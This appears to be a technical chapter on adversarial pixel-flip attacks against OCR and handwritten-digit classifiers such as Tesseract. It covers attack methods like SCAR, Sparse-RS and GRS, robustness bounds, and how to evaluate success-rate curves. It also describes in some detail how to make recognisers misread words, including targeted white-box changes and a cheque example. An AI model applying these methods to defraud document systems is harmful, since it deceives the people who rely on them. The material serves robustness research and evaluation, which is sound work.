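Many units in a neural network respond to combinations of pixels. One example is a unit with the output max(0, a + b + c − 2), where a, b and c are neighbouring pixels with the value 1 for ink and 0 for paper. The unit outputs 1 if all three contain ink and 0 otherwise. When all three contain ink, erasing one switches the unit off, and erasing another then changes nothing. If they all start blank, the unit switches on only when the third is inked. A single flip can therefore create or remove the gain from flipping another pixel.

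Attacks deal with this by updating their information as they go. SCAR remeasures the gains after each flip. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses a white-box attack that recalculates the gradients after every two pixels it changes. Beerens and Higham found that an attack based on a single linear approximation of the network needed noticeably larger changes than one that updated the approximation over many small steps.

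*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how accurate linear predictions from the gradient are when an attack changes single pixels completely. The experiments used colour photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about text. On nine networks that classify small photographs, the predicted effect of changing a pixel correlated with the true effect at only 0.10 to 0.28. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were almost useless.

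The true effects, however, nearly added up. When the researchers changed one pixel and restored another, the combined effect closely matched the sum of the two separate effects (correlation 0.95 to 1.00). If OCR models behave similarly, this helps explain why a simple greedy search works so well on them. SCAR measures the real effect of each flip, and those effects may stay roughly additive from one step to the next even where the gradient is misleading.

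### What the gains looked like for "idle"

SCAR needed five pixel flips to make Tesseract read the printed word "idle" as "die". Balkanski and colleagues plotted the gain from flipping each pixel at all five steps, which gives a rare view of how a working OCR system responds to single flips.

Most flips made Tesseract more confident in the correct word, which Balkanski and colleagues call surprising but do not explain. One possible reason is that Tesseract's average confidence on clean words, 0.906, leaves room for a flip to raise it.

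The few pixels with large gains were clustered, as SCAR's search assumes. To misread "idle" as "die", Tesseract has to miss the first "i" and read the "l" as an "i". In Arial, the main difference between "l" and "i" is a small gap below the dot, so whitening one or two adjacent pixels near the top of the "l" may have been enough to make Tesseract read it as an "i".

The pixels' ranking also stayed partly the same from one flip to the next. These results come from one word, so the proportions could be quite different for other words or larger type.

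### Why random flips usually fail

If most flips help the recogniser, an attacker who picks pixels at random will mostly strengthen the correct reading. Suppose a word has 300 candidate pixels and a margin of 1.9. Suppose also that flipping any one of ten pixels lowers the margin by 0.5, flipping any of the other 290 raises it by 0.05, and these effects add up. Four flips succeed only if all four are among the ten useful pixels, which would happen about once in 1.6 million attempts with random flips. An attacker who tests all 300 pixels before each flip needs only about 1,200 queries.

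This also explains how an OCR system can cope with dusty scans and still fail under attack. Dust lands anywhere on the page, and its effects on the output are mostly small or partly cancel out. An attacker picks the rare pixels whose effects are large and add up.

A random search can still succeed if the attacker checks the result of each change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an example in which the attacker may change 20 of 1,024 pixels and needs ten of the 50 useful ones. Choosing a new random set of 20 each time succeeds at most about once in 70 million attempts. Swapping one pixel at a time for a random new one, and keeping the swap only if it lowers the margin, takes about 300 steps on average. SimBA makes no such swaps, so it keeps any flip that helped, even if only slightly.

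### Characters that differ by one stroke

Some pixels may have large gains because many characters have nearly the same shape. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* points out that the evidence for a "1" includes the absence of a horizontal bar at the top, which would make it a "7". The blank pixels where the bar would go are as informative as the ink.

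Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023), in *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, tested this on capital letters in 3,124 fonts. They trained a network that read 95.7% of the test letters correctly, then attacked the roughly 28,700 images it got right. At each step, their white-box attack changed the pixels by a small amount, and they counted the steps until the network misread the letter. The errors mostly led to similar letters, but often in one direction only:

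| Letters | Images misread in this direction | Images misread in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| E → F | 1,042 | 455 |
| A → R | 591 | 33 |
| H → F | 418 | 20 |
| T → F | 415 | 25 |
| B → E | 383 | 10 |
| L → U | 337 | 16 |

Kataoka and colleagues explain the imbalance in terms of each letter's nearest neighbor. The nearest letter to "A" may be "R", while the nearest to "R" is "K". An attacked "R" therefore tends to be misread as "K" before it can be misread as "A".

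The attack was not always easier when two letters had similar shapes. Turning "O" into "Q", which only needs a tail, took 17.0 steps on average, but turning "B" into "H" took only 11.4. Each average covers only the images that ended up as the second letter, and these may have been unusual. The attack also added grey around the strokes, somewhat like blurring, so the number of steps doesn't show how many black-and-white flips each error would need.

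A fairly small change can also make people read a different digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest change that would make a human reader see each of 100 MNIST digits as another digit. For each image, their program found a similar image of a different digit, aligned the two and copied over only some of the groups of pixels that differed. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

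For 55 of the 100 altered images, at least 70% of the readers agreed on the same new digit. These images differed from the originals by an average of 25.9 pixels (median 25). In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into a "5".

These numbers seem to conflict with the legibility study by Papernot and colleagues, in which most people could still read digits with up to 112 altered pixels. The results differ because Papernot and colleagues chose pixels that would mislead a network, whereas Tramèr and colleagues chose pixels that would form a new digit. Changing twenty pixels can affect a reader more than changing a hundred if the twenty close one loop and open another and the hundred leave the loops intact.

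In the SCAR experiments, the attack could flip up to 20 pixels in a digit with 100 pixels of ink, as many as it took to turn the "3" into a "5". A few of SCAR's successes near the limit could therefore be images that people would also read differently. This is much less likely for the 80% of digits that needed seven flips or fewer.

### Responses to marks that people ignore

Small differences between characters cannot explain every error. Papernot and colleagues added ink to digits to make them be misread as each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, changing 32 pixels on average, even though many of the digit pairs differ by more than one stroke. "1" and "7" were the hardest digits to produce, as one would expect when the attacker can only add ink, but even these attacks often worked. Beerens and Higham found that "0" was most often easiest to pass off as "5" (38%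 of cases), although the two digits do not look much alike.

Papernot and colleagues also ran their attack on a blank image, adding ink until the network classified it as the digit they wanted. People could clearly recognise the resulting images of "0", "2", "3" and "5", but the other digits were much harder to recognise.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested how well people can tell what a network has responded to. They showed 200 people 100 digits altered by the attack of Papernot and colleagues, and asked which digit the machine had reported. Participants could not choose the original digit. They found that 89% of participants matched the machine's answers more often than would be expected by chance.

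Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. The average participant matched the machine on 16% of the digits, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. Both results can be true, because someone who matches the machine on 12 of 100 digits is already above chance. But the 16% average is the better measure of how much people and the network have in common, and it is low. People can detect a little of what misled the network, but they seldom see the same digit.

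In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap with printed text. They added small accents and other marks to letters, which fooled models that process images of text, including models published by Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google. The marks did not affect people's understanding in a user study. Such marks are usually bigger than a single flipped pixel.

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) compared how nine models and 30 people classified handwritten digits. For each pair of models, the researchers gradually changed random noise until one model confidently classified it as, say, a "7" and the other as a "3". The participants rated 720 of these images and 100 normal digits. When both models in a pair were ordinary classifiers, the images mostly looked meaningless to people.

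The model that best matched human judgement was built by Schott and colleagues, who also designed the Pointwise attack. It has a separate network for each digit, which learns what images of that digit look like, and it picks the digit that best accounts for the whole image. Golan and colleagues built an ordinary classifier with ten separate networks, but it did not match people any better, so the advantage seems to come from learning what digits look like rather than from using more networks. None of the nine models fully predicted the human ratings, however.

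Models can also fail to respond to changes that people consider important. Tramèr and colleagues tested models on altered images that people read as a new digit. An ordinary network matched the human reading on 80% of them, the model by Schott and colleagues on 58%, and a model designed to resist changes to a few pixels on 38%. The last two did worse than the ordinary network, although one of them had come closest to people in another test. They had become less sensitive to meaningless marks, but also to strokes that change a digit.

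### Gaps in the training data

A model may also fail because it was never trained on anything like the altered image. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that such clean data lets models rely on features that do not define a digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST image shows an "8", although people do not recognise an "8" by how much ink it contains. A model that relies on this clue can do well on the test images because they are equally tidy.

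Some results fit this explanation. Kataoka and colleagues found that letters in decorative fonts, which look unlike most examples of the same letter, were often the easiest to attack. But an unusual "A" may also look more like an "H" or an "R", so the cause could be its shape rather than its rarity. The compact networks for Arabic letters were trained on clean images and misread most letters after random noise was added, but that noise may have been strong.

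Other evidence suggests that missing examples are only part of the problem. Golan and colleagues trained one version of a network on many images that were not digits, and it still labelled patterns as digits when people could not recognise them. The "idle" results are also hard to explain by unfamiliarity alone. Most flips raised Tesseract's confidence, whereas one would expect most to lower it unless its training included similar specks.

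Tramèr and colleagues found that adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made models hardened against changes in shade agree with people somewhat more often on altered digits. These models still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

Adding random dirt to the training images might do little against an attacker who chooses each pixel. In the earlier example with 300 pixels, only about one in 1.6 million random sets of four flips causes an error. A training collection could include a great many dirty images without containing any of these sets, which makes the explanation difficult to test.

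### Classifiers that withstand many flips

A classifier does not have to fail after a few flips. For a linear classifier with random templates, Theorem 1 of Balkanski and colleagues guarantees that at least one image in each class withstands d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 flips, where d is the number of pixels and m is the number of labels. With 784 pixels and ten labels, this is 196 − 30.04 = 165.96, or 165 whole flips.

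The classifier picks the label whose template matches the image in the most pixels. Two random templates differ in 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so it is easy to find ten templates where every pair differs in at least 332 pixels, as the proof requires.

Suppose an image is identical to the template for "4". After t flips, it differs from that template in t pixels and from every other template in at least 332 − t. It keeps its label as long as t is smaller than 332 − t, which is true for up to 165 flips.

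The linear margin gives the same answer. With pixel values of −1 and 1, as in the proof, the template image has a margin of more than 663 over every other label, and no flip can reduce a margin by more than 4. The "4" in the earlier example had a margin of 1.9 and a largest gain of 0.6, so its ratio of margin to gain was far smaller. The template image is robust because its evidence is spread evenly over hundreds of pixels.

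Theorem 1 covers only the most robust image in each class. Theorem 2 covers random images, in which each pixel is black or white with equal probability. Its classifier assigns one of two labels, depending on whether more or less than half of the pixels are white. If exactly half are white, the first pixel determines the label. Balkanski and colleagues prove that changing this classifier's label for a random image of d pixels takes at least √d/8 flips on average, or 3.5 for 784 pixels.

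A direct estimate gives a higher number. The count of white pixels in a random image averages 392, with a standard deviation of √784/2 = 14. Its average distance from 392 is about √(d/2π), where d = 784 is the number of pixels, or 11.2 pixels. The attacker has to close this distance, and each flip changes the count by one, so a typical attack takes about 11 flips.

The printed proof of Theorem 2 contains a slip. It gives the probability that a random image from one class has s white pixels as the number of such images divided by 2ᵈ, the number of all possible images. Each class contains only half of all images, so the divisor should be 2ᵈ⁻¹, which doubles the probability. But the proof also counts values of s on both sides of d/2, although each class lies almost entirely on one side. This doubles the number of values and cancels the missing factor of two. The bound of 3.5 therefore still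 holds, and the direct estimate of 11 is well above it.

No other classifier could do much better on random images. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that, for any classifier that misreads 1% of such images, flipping about 1.17√d of an image's d pixels is enough, on average, to turn it into one the classifier misreads. For 784 pixels, this is about 33 flips. With four times as many pixels, only about twice as many flips would be enough, so larger images can be attacked by flipping a smaller share of their pixels. Diochnos and colleagues caution that such results do not cover the distributions that produce real images.

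### Why these classifiers cannot read text

Almost all possible images look like static, and images of digits and letters are a tiny, very unusual fraction of the total. The classifier in Theorem 2 would give every normal MNIST digit the same label, so it cannot tell a "3" from an "8". It is very robust on these images, however. If a digit has 100 pixels of ink, an attacker would have to turn at least 292 of the 684 white pixels black to change the label.

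The templates in Theorem 1 are also unrelated to the shapes of digits. A handwritten "4" differs from each random template in about 392 pixels, and its label depends on which template happens to match it slightly better. By a rough calculation, the best template typically matches only seven or eight more pixels than the second best. Each well-chosen flip reduces this lead by two, so about four flips would change the label. Although the classifier withstands 165 flips on its own templates, it is more fragile on real digits than the CNN that SCAR attacked.

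A recogniser that reads correctly has to give different labels to some images that are close together, which limits how robust it can be. The "3" and the "5" from the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues differ in 20 pixels, so an image halfway between them differs from each in ten. Whatever label the recogniser gives this image, ten flips are enough to change the label of at least one of the two digits. A recogniser that reads both digits correctly can therefore be guaranteed to withstand at most nine flips on both. For two images 25 pixels apart, the median in that experiment, the limit is 12.

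A person might also be unsure about the halfway image, so a changed reading there is not necessarily a mistake. These limits apply only to pairs this close, and other digits could be more robust. Still, 12 flips is not far above the seven that fooled the CNN on most digits. A better recogniser could close that gap, but it could not get near 165 flips on digits like these.

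## What the success-rate curves show about robustness

Seven flips fooled the CNN on 80% of the digits, but this is only one point on a curve. An attack's L0 curve gives, for every number of flips k, the share of initially correctly read images that the attack makes the recogniser misread with k flips or fewer. If d(x) is the number of flips the attack needed on image x, the curve is

S(k) = (number of images with d(x) ≤ k) / (number of images attacked)

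In a hypothetical example, an attack can flip up to 20 pixels in each of ten images. It succeeds on nine of them, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 12 flips, and fails on the tenth.

| Flips allowed | Images misread | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | 60% |
| 7 to 11 | 8 | 80% |
| 12 to 20 | 9 | 90% |

This curve can't fall, since an image that the recogniser misreads after three flips also counts as misread at four. SCAR stops at the first error, so one run per image gives the whole curve. Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, uses all k pixels from the start, so researchers have to run it separately for each k. A curve from separate runs can still dip if a search goes badly at a larger budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats such a dip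 as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

### A stronger attack can only raise the curve

Suppose a better attack needs only six flips to fool the recogniser on the image that previously took 12. The success rate at six flips then rises from 60% to 70%. No later attack can lower that rate, because the altered images that fooled the recogniser already exist. Each point on the curve is therefore a lower bound on how vulnerable the recogniser is on those images.

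Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the same argument that more computation can only lower robust accuracy, the share of all images that a model still gets right under attack. They use this to save time when comparing models. If a quick attack already pushes a new model's curve below that of a thoroughly tested one, they reject the new model without running the slower attack. Further attacks could not raise the new model's curve, although a stronger attack on the older model might still reverse the order.

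A published curve can be far from the true one. Schott and colleagues tested ABS, their model with a separate network for each digit, by running Pointwise ten times on each image. With up to 12 changed pixels, the model misread 31% of the digits. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) attacked the same model with five runs of 10,000 queries each, and it misread 55%. For a version of ABS that binarises its input, the share rose from 23% to 51%. The models were the same in both tests, and although each figure comes from only 100 digits, the increases are large.

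Attacks can't show that a recogniser is safe up to some number of flips. That takes a mathematical proof, known as a certificate.

### From success rate to robust accuracy

The success rate leaves out images that the recogniser misreads without any attack. To convert it to robust accuracy, multiply the share that survived the attack by the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images:

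robust accuracy at k flips ≤ clean accuracy × (1 − S(k))

For the CNN, this gives 0.99 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.198, so at most about 20% of digits would withstand an attacker allowed seven flips. The formula has "≤" because a better attack might succeed on more digits. It also counts images the CNN misread before the attack as misread under attack, since the attacker can leave them unchanged. The result is approximate because the 99% accuracy was measured on the whole test set and the 80% attack success rate on 100 digits.

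*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) uses both measures, and its clean accuracies show why the success rate alone can mislead. A defence based on JPEG compression lowered one model's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 86.8%. If an attack succeeded on half of the correctly classified images with or without the defence, the success rates would be equal, but the defence would lower robust accuracy from 45.4% to 43.4%.

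Tesseract has a clean accuracy of 96.5%, and the attack success rate at one flip is about 50%, so Tesseract's robust accuracy at one flip is at most about 48%. It is probably lower, because the success rate does not count misreadings that are not dictionary words.

### Counting queries instead of flips

A query curve shows the share of images that the recogniser misreads within a given number of queries. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting one curve against the size of the change to the image and another against the effort spent finding that change.

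The smallest number of flips that causes an error depends only on the image and the recogniser, but the number of queries needed to find those flips also depends on how the attacker searches. Suppose exactly one pixel of an MNIST digit causes an error when flipped, so the smallest number of flips is one for any attacker. An attacker who tests pixels in random order finds that pixel after about 392 queries on average. An attacker who tests only 150 edge pixels needs at most 150 queries if the pixel is among them. An attacker with access to the gradients might find it on the first try.

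A query curve therefore measures how many queries an attacker needs, which can matter a great deal in practice. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, list three things that can limit queries: restrictions set by the service, the price, and the attacker's wish to avoid suspicion. These limits need not apply to someone who has the model on their own hardware, even in encrypted form. A downloadable recogniser such as Tesseract would be hardly any safer if fooling it took 10,000 queries instead of 1,000.

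A success rate that rises slowly with the number of queries may also reflect a lack of research into attacks. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found few designed for services that return only the top few confidence scores. They built a better attack for this setting, but it still did worse than existing attacks that see only the label. More information should help an attacker, so the label-only attacks probably did better because researchers had spent much more effort on them.

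Papers also measure an attack's computation in different units. Scionis and colleagues count one forward and one backward run of the network as two queries, while *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts them as the equivalent of three forward runs. The same 10,000-step attack therefore counts as 20,000 queries by the first measure and 30,000 forward runs by the second.

### Fewer queries or fewer pixels

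An attack can do well on one curve and badly on the other. SimBA reached its final success rate on digits after very few queries, but its images had the most flips. Experiments with an attack called EvoBA show that an attacker can also make this trade deliberately.

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) describes an attack that works in rounds. In each round, it makes several altered copies of the current image, submits them all to the model and keeps the one that gets the lowest confidence in the true label. The paper tests the attack against a LeNet network using 200 grey-scale MNIST digits. All three settings in the table changed one pixel per round and succeeded on every digit.

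| Copies per round | Average queries | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 301 | 29 |
| 20 | 549 | 27 |
| 40 | 894 | 22 |

With 40 copies, the attack compares more options before making a change, so it needs fewer changes but about three times as many queries. The better setting depends on whether the attacker cares more about limiting queries or keeping the changed pixels from being noticed.

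Two query curves can also cross, so the attack that does better at 100 queries may do worse at 1,000. On small colour photographs, Ilie and colleagues compared EvoBA with an attack that repeatedly changes many random pixels of the original image at once. The random attack had the higher success rate up to 112 queries, because it quickly fooled the network on the easiest images. It then levelled off at 69.5%, while EvoBA reached 100%.

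### Why a curve levels off

SimBA's curve on digits levelled off at about 40% because the attack had used up its flips, not because the CNN could resist any attack on the other 60%. With no limit on flips, any attack should eventually succeed on every image, if only by redrawing it as another character. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends extending the curve until the success rate reaches 100%. SCAR's success rate on words read by Tesseract likewise stopped at 76%, but an attacker with enough flips could turn "game" into "name" by erasing the "g" and drawing an "n".

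A curve can also level off because the search stopped too early or got stuck. The guide suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. It notes that attacks that don't use gradients sometimes need more than 100,000 queries.

The right-hand end of the SCAR curves is also hard to interpret because the flip budget depended on the amount of ink in each image. A thin "1" might get 9 flips and a heavy "0" might get 30. If the attack on the "1" had not succeeded by the ninth flip, it stopped there, but the curve still counts it as a failure at 15 flips. Beyond the smallest budget in the collection, the curve therefore understates what an attacker with the stated number of flips could do.

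Differences in budget also make it risky to compare final success rates across datasets or papers. *Back in Black* (2021) describes each published success rate by what counts as an error and whether the number of queries and the size of the change were limited. A direct comparison is fair only if all of these match, including the limits themselves. On MNIST, for example, SimBA succeeded on about 40% of digits in the SCAR experiments and 56% in those by Ilie and colleagues. But Ilie and colleagues used grey-scale images, a different network and steps of 0.2 instead of full flips, so we can't tell from the difference which network was more robust.

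### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers often average the number of flips or queries over successful attacks only, so failing on difficult images can make an attack look more efficient. In the example with ten images, the nine successes took 5.4 flips on average. With a budget of five flips, only five attacks would have succeeded, and the average would have fallen to 3.4 even though the attack fooled the recogniser on far fewer images.

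In the EvoBA experiments, SimBA appeared faster than EvoBA because it succeeded on fewer digits. SimBA averaged 197 queries per success but succeeded on only 56% of the digits. EvoBA, with ten copies per round, averaged 301 queries per success, but only 193 on the 56% of digits that took it the fewest queries.

Croce and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all images and including the queries spent on failures. In one of their tests, an attack that succeeded on 40.6% of images had a median of 10,000 queries, which was the limit. That median doesn't show how many queries the successes took, but it does show that the attack often failed. The same method works for flips. If the failed image in the invented example counts as 20 flips, the average over all ten images rises to 6.9, and the true average for this attack must be higher.

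Another solution is to compare attacks under the same limit on changed pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that the CornerSearch attack changed the fewest pixels on average but succeeded less often than SparseFool, which succeeded on every image. CornerSearch's average may have been low only because it failed on the difficult images. But when both attacks were limited to 100 pixels, CornerSearch still did better, succeeding on 64.0% of images compared with 49.4% for SparseFool.

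### What a pixel count leaves out

The number of pixels an attack must flip can depend on the scan's resolution. At three times the resolution, the same mark covers nine times as many pixels, so a recogniser could seem nine times as robust. Dividing the number of flipped pixels by the number of ink pixels in the character makes results easier to compare. For example, 7 flips on a digit with 100 ink pixels and 63 flips on one with 900 both come to 7%.

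Papers on colour images count changes differently. Ilie and colleagues count a changed colour pixel as three changes, one for each colour value, so their average of 17.7 on small photographs is about six pixels, and their 247 on large ones is about 82. Croce and colleagues tested both definitions with a limit of 50 changes. One network misclassified 98.2% of the images when the limit applied to whole pixels and 92.8% when it applied to separate colour values. The second figure is lower because changing all three values of a pixel used up three of the 50 changes.

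L0 also doesn't measure where the changed pixels are, so Vanilla-SCAR is slightly ahead of SCAR on the L0 curve even though its changes are easier to see. A test with human readers could fix this, for example by counting an attack as successful only if most readers notice nothing wrong.

### Rejected and meaningless outputs

In the Tesseract experiment, non-words and rejected images counted as failures for the attacker. This makes the curve less useful to a scanning service that has to pay staff to deal with every unreadable page.

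Suppose an OCR system reads 100 altered words, mistaking 50 for other dictionary words and 20 for non-words, rejecting 10, and reading 20 correctly. The attack's success rate could be 50%, 70% or 80%, depending on which outputs count as successes. Separate curves for each outcome would let readers choose the definition that fits their use. When a system rejects a cheque, a person usually looks at the image, which costs money but may stop the fraud.

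A high rejection rate can also make a system look robust. A recogniser that rejected every image would never return a wrong word, but it would be useless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore asks researchers to show how many ordinary images a system rejects as it is made stricter about suspicious ones.

### How precise a curve from 100 images can be

Another random sample of 100 digits would have given a slightly different curve. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a success rate of 80% on 100 images, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 8 points, so the true rate for this attack could plausibly be from 72% to 88%.

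| Result | Images | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| CNN on digits, 80% at seven flips | 100 | ±8 points |
| Tesseract, about 50% at one flip | 100 | ±10 points |
| Cheques, 17.1% | 111 | ±7 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. A margin of 2 points at a success rate of 80% would take about 1,540 images. The formula is unreliable near 100%, where it gives a margin of almost zero. If an attack succeeds on all 100 images, the true rate could still be as low as about 97%, since an attack with that rate would succeed on all 100 about one time in 20.

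Testing a million digits would almost eliminate the margin of error, but the success-rate curve would still be only a lower bound, because more images do not correct for a weak attack.

Small samples are more useful for comparing two attacks on the same images, because neither attack has easier images than the other. The comparison depends only on images where one attack succeeds and the other fails. Suppose SCAR fooled the CNN on all 100 digits and Pointwise fooled it on 85. All 15 disagreements would favour SCAR. If the two attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split this one-sided would happen about once in 16,000 times. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses to compare attacks on colour photographs.

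### When the choice of attack changes the verdict

That study shows how much a curve can depend on the attack. It tested two networks, sAT and sTRADES, whose developers had trained them on images altered by a sparse attack, which changes only a few pixels. Both networks classify small colour photographs rather than text, so the numbers do not carry over to OCR, but the same measurement problem could arise with any model.

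The two main attacks in the study choose which pixels to change in very different ways. Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) is a white-box attack. It gives every pixel a score for whether to change it, uses the gradient to update these scores and the new colours, and accepts every step even if the result is worse. Sparse-RS does not use the gradient. It starts with k random pixels set to extreme colours, then repeatedly swaps some of them for others and keeps a swap only if it brings the model closer to an error. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

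This table shows the percentage of images that sAT still classified correctly under each attack. The row for 20 pixels comes from 2,000 images and the others from 1,000.

| Pixels allowed | sPGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

The network's error rate hardly rises under sPGD as the attacker changes more pixels, but Sparse-RS makes it misclassify four fifths of the images at 30 pixels. Across the sAT and sTRADES networks, the two versions of sPGD left 75–84% of images correctly classified at 20 pixels, while Sparse-RS left 35–61%.

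The nearly flat curve should have been a warning. So should the fact that an attack without gradients beat one that used them, which often means the gradient is misleading. In this case, the developers had trained both networks against sPGD itself. When the study measured the effect of single pixels, those the gradient ranked highly tended to be worse choices than those it ranked lower.

Sparse-RS does not always beat sPGD. On one network for large photographs, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images unbroken when allowed to change 50 pixels, while the stronger version of sPGD left 30.5%. Researchers therefore often combine the two. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes this combination, called sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two versions of sPGD and then Sparse-RS, with 10,000 steps each, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. To save time, each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones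 did not break.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proposes replacing this combination with a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS makes swaps, but it uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to swap and what colours to give them. It accepts a swap only if the model's actual output moves closer to an error. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight of 18 tests and at most one percentage point weaker in all but one. Its maximum computation was less than half that of sparse-AutoAttack.

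On sTRADES, GRS left 58.0% of images unbroken, compared with 61.3% for sparse-AutoAttack, a standard combination of three attacks. GRS broke 100 images that sparse-AutoAttack had missed, but missed 33 that sparse-AutoAttack had broken. Only 56.3% of images survived both, so sparse-AutoAttack alone had overstated this network's robustness by at least five points.

A new attack can also change which of two models looks better. The study includes one network hardened against small changes to every pixel (L∞) and another hardened against changes with a small L2 distance. Under sparse-AutoAttack with ten pixels, the first network still classified 23.6% of images correctly and the second 31.3%. With 20 pixels, the first was ahead, with 6.3% against 4.7%. Also counting the images that GRS broke at 20 pixels lowers these figures to 3.8% and 3.9%, so the two networks are practically tied.

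Rankings based only on gradient attacks deserve particular caution. Scionis and colleagues use such attacks to rank 20 networks for the same small photographs by their whole L0 curves, and a network that appears to be sTRADES comes first. One of the attacks, σ-zero, left 85.8% of images unbroken on sTRADES in the GRS study, compared with 58.0% for GRS. The network may well deserve a high place, since most others in the GRS study had less than 15% of images unbroken at 20 pixels, but its curve probably makes it look much more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unreliable for models with steps that have no useful gradient. Binarisation is such a step, so a test of an OCR system should include attacks that work by trial and error.

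### What a curve for an OCR system should report

Balkanski and colleagues report more about their Tesseract experiment than many other researchers do about theirs, and their account is a useful guide to what a complete one would include.

| What to report | What the Tesseract experiment gives |
|---|---|
| Version and clean accuracy | Version 4.1.1, 96.5% on 1,000 words |
| Number of images and margin of error | 100 words, no margin |
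| Height of the letters and width of the strokes, in pixels | Only the font and point size |
| Flips allowed for each image | One fifth of the average ink per letter, so the limit varies |
| What the attacker sees | Confidence values |
| Flips and queries | A curve of each kind |
| Best result for each image over all attacks | Not given |
| Wrong words, non-words and rejections | Only dictionary words count, with no separate totals for the rest |
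| Whether people notice the changes | Sample images, no test with readers |

The easiest improvement would be to take the best result from any attack for each image, since Balkanski and colleagues had already run several attacks on the same words. Pointwise had the highest success rate on Tesseract, but SCAR may have succeeded on some words where Pointwise failed. If so, the combined curve would be higher than the curve for either attack.

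It would also help to publish the number of flips and queries and the final output for every image and attack. Other researchers could then apply a smaller budget, count rejections differently or add a new attack's results without repeating the experiment. This might be their only way to check the curve for commercial cheque software, where each query is expensive.

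## Changing chosen words with full knowledge of the model

In most of the attacks so far, any wrong reading counts as a success, and SCAR finds useful pixels by testing them one at a time. An attacker who knows the recogniser's parameters can choose the wrong text in advance and calculate how each pixel in a line affects the reading. Song and Shmatikov used this knowledge to make Tesseract read printed words as their opposites, changing shades of grey instead of flipping pixels.

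### Steering a whole line

Let x be the original image of a line, x′ the altered image and t′ the text the attacker wants. Song and Shmatikov look for the x′ that solves this problem:

minimise c · L(x′, t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

L is the CTC loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the recogniser gives to t′. Lowering it makes the chosen text more likely. The loss is 6.9 when the probability is 0.001, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. The second term is the squared L2 distance, which keeps the altered image close to the original.

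The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and was 20 in the single-word experiment. With that value, raising the probability of t′ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the first term by 20 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 11.8, so the change lowers the total if it adds less than 11.8 to the squared distance.

CTC adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that give t′, so the attacker doesn't have to decide where each new letter should begin. The gradient shows whether each pixel should become lighter or darker to reduce the total loss. The attack changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats this 1,000 times.

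Pixel values have to stay between −1 and 1. A standard trick is to write each pixel as tanh(ω), which always lies in that range, and let the attack adjust ω freely. The formula printed in the paper has an extra division by two. Taken literally, it would keep every pixel between −0.5 and 0.5, so none could be pure black or white.

Minimising the squared distance favours many faint changes over a few strong ones. Turning one black pixel white adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance, and so does changing 100 pixels by 0.2 each. For words in Arial, the average L2 distance was 3.10. Its square is 9.6, less than turning three black pixels white would add. Song and Shmatikov write that the attack affects only a tiny fraction of the pixels in an image. That is plausible for a full page with a few changed words, but they give no pixel count, and the fraction could be large within an attacked word.

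### Why an exact text is harder to reach

To make a recogniser read "hire" as "fire", an attack has to produce text of the right length with the right character in every position. To change one letter in a line of 60, it also has to keep the other 59 the same in the output.

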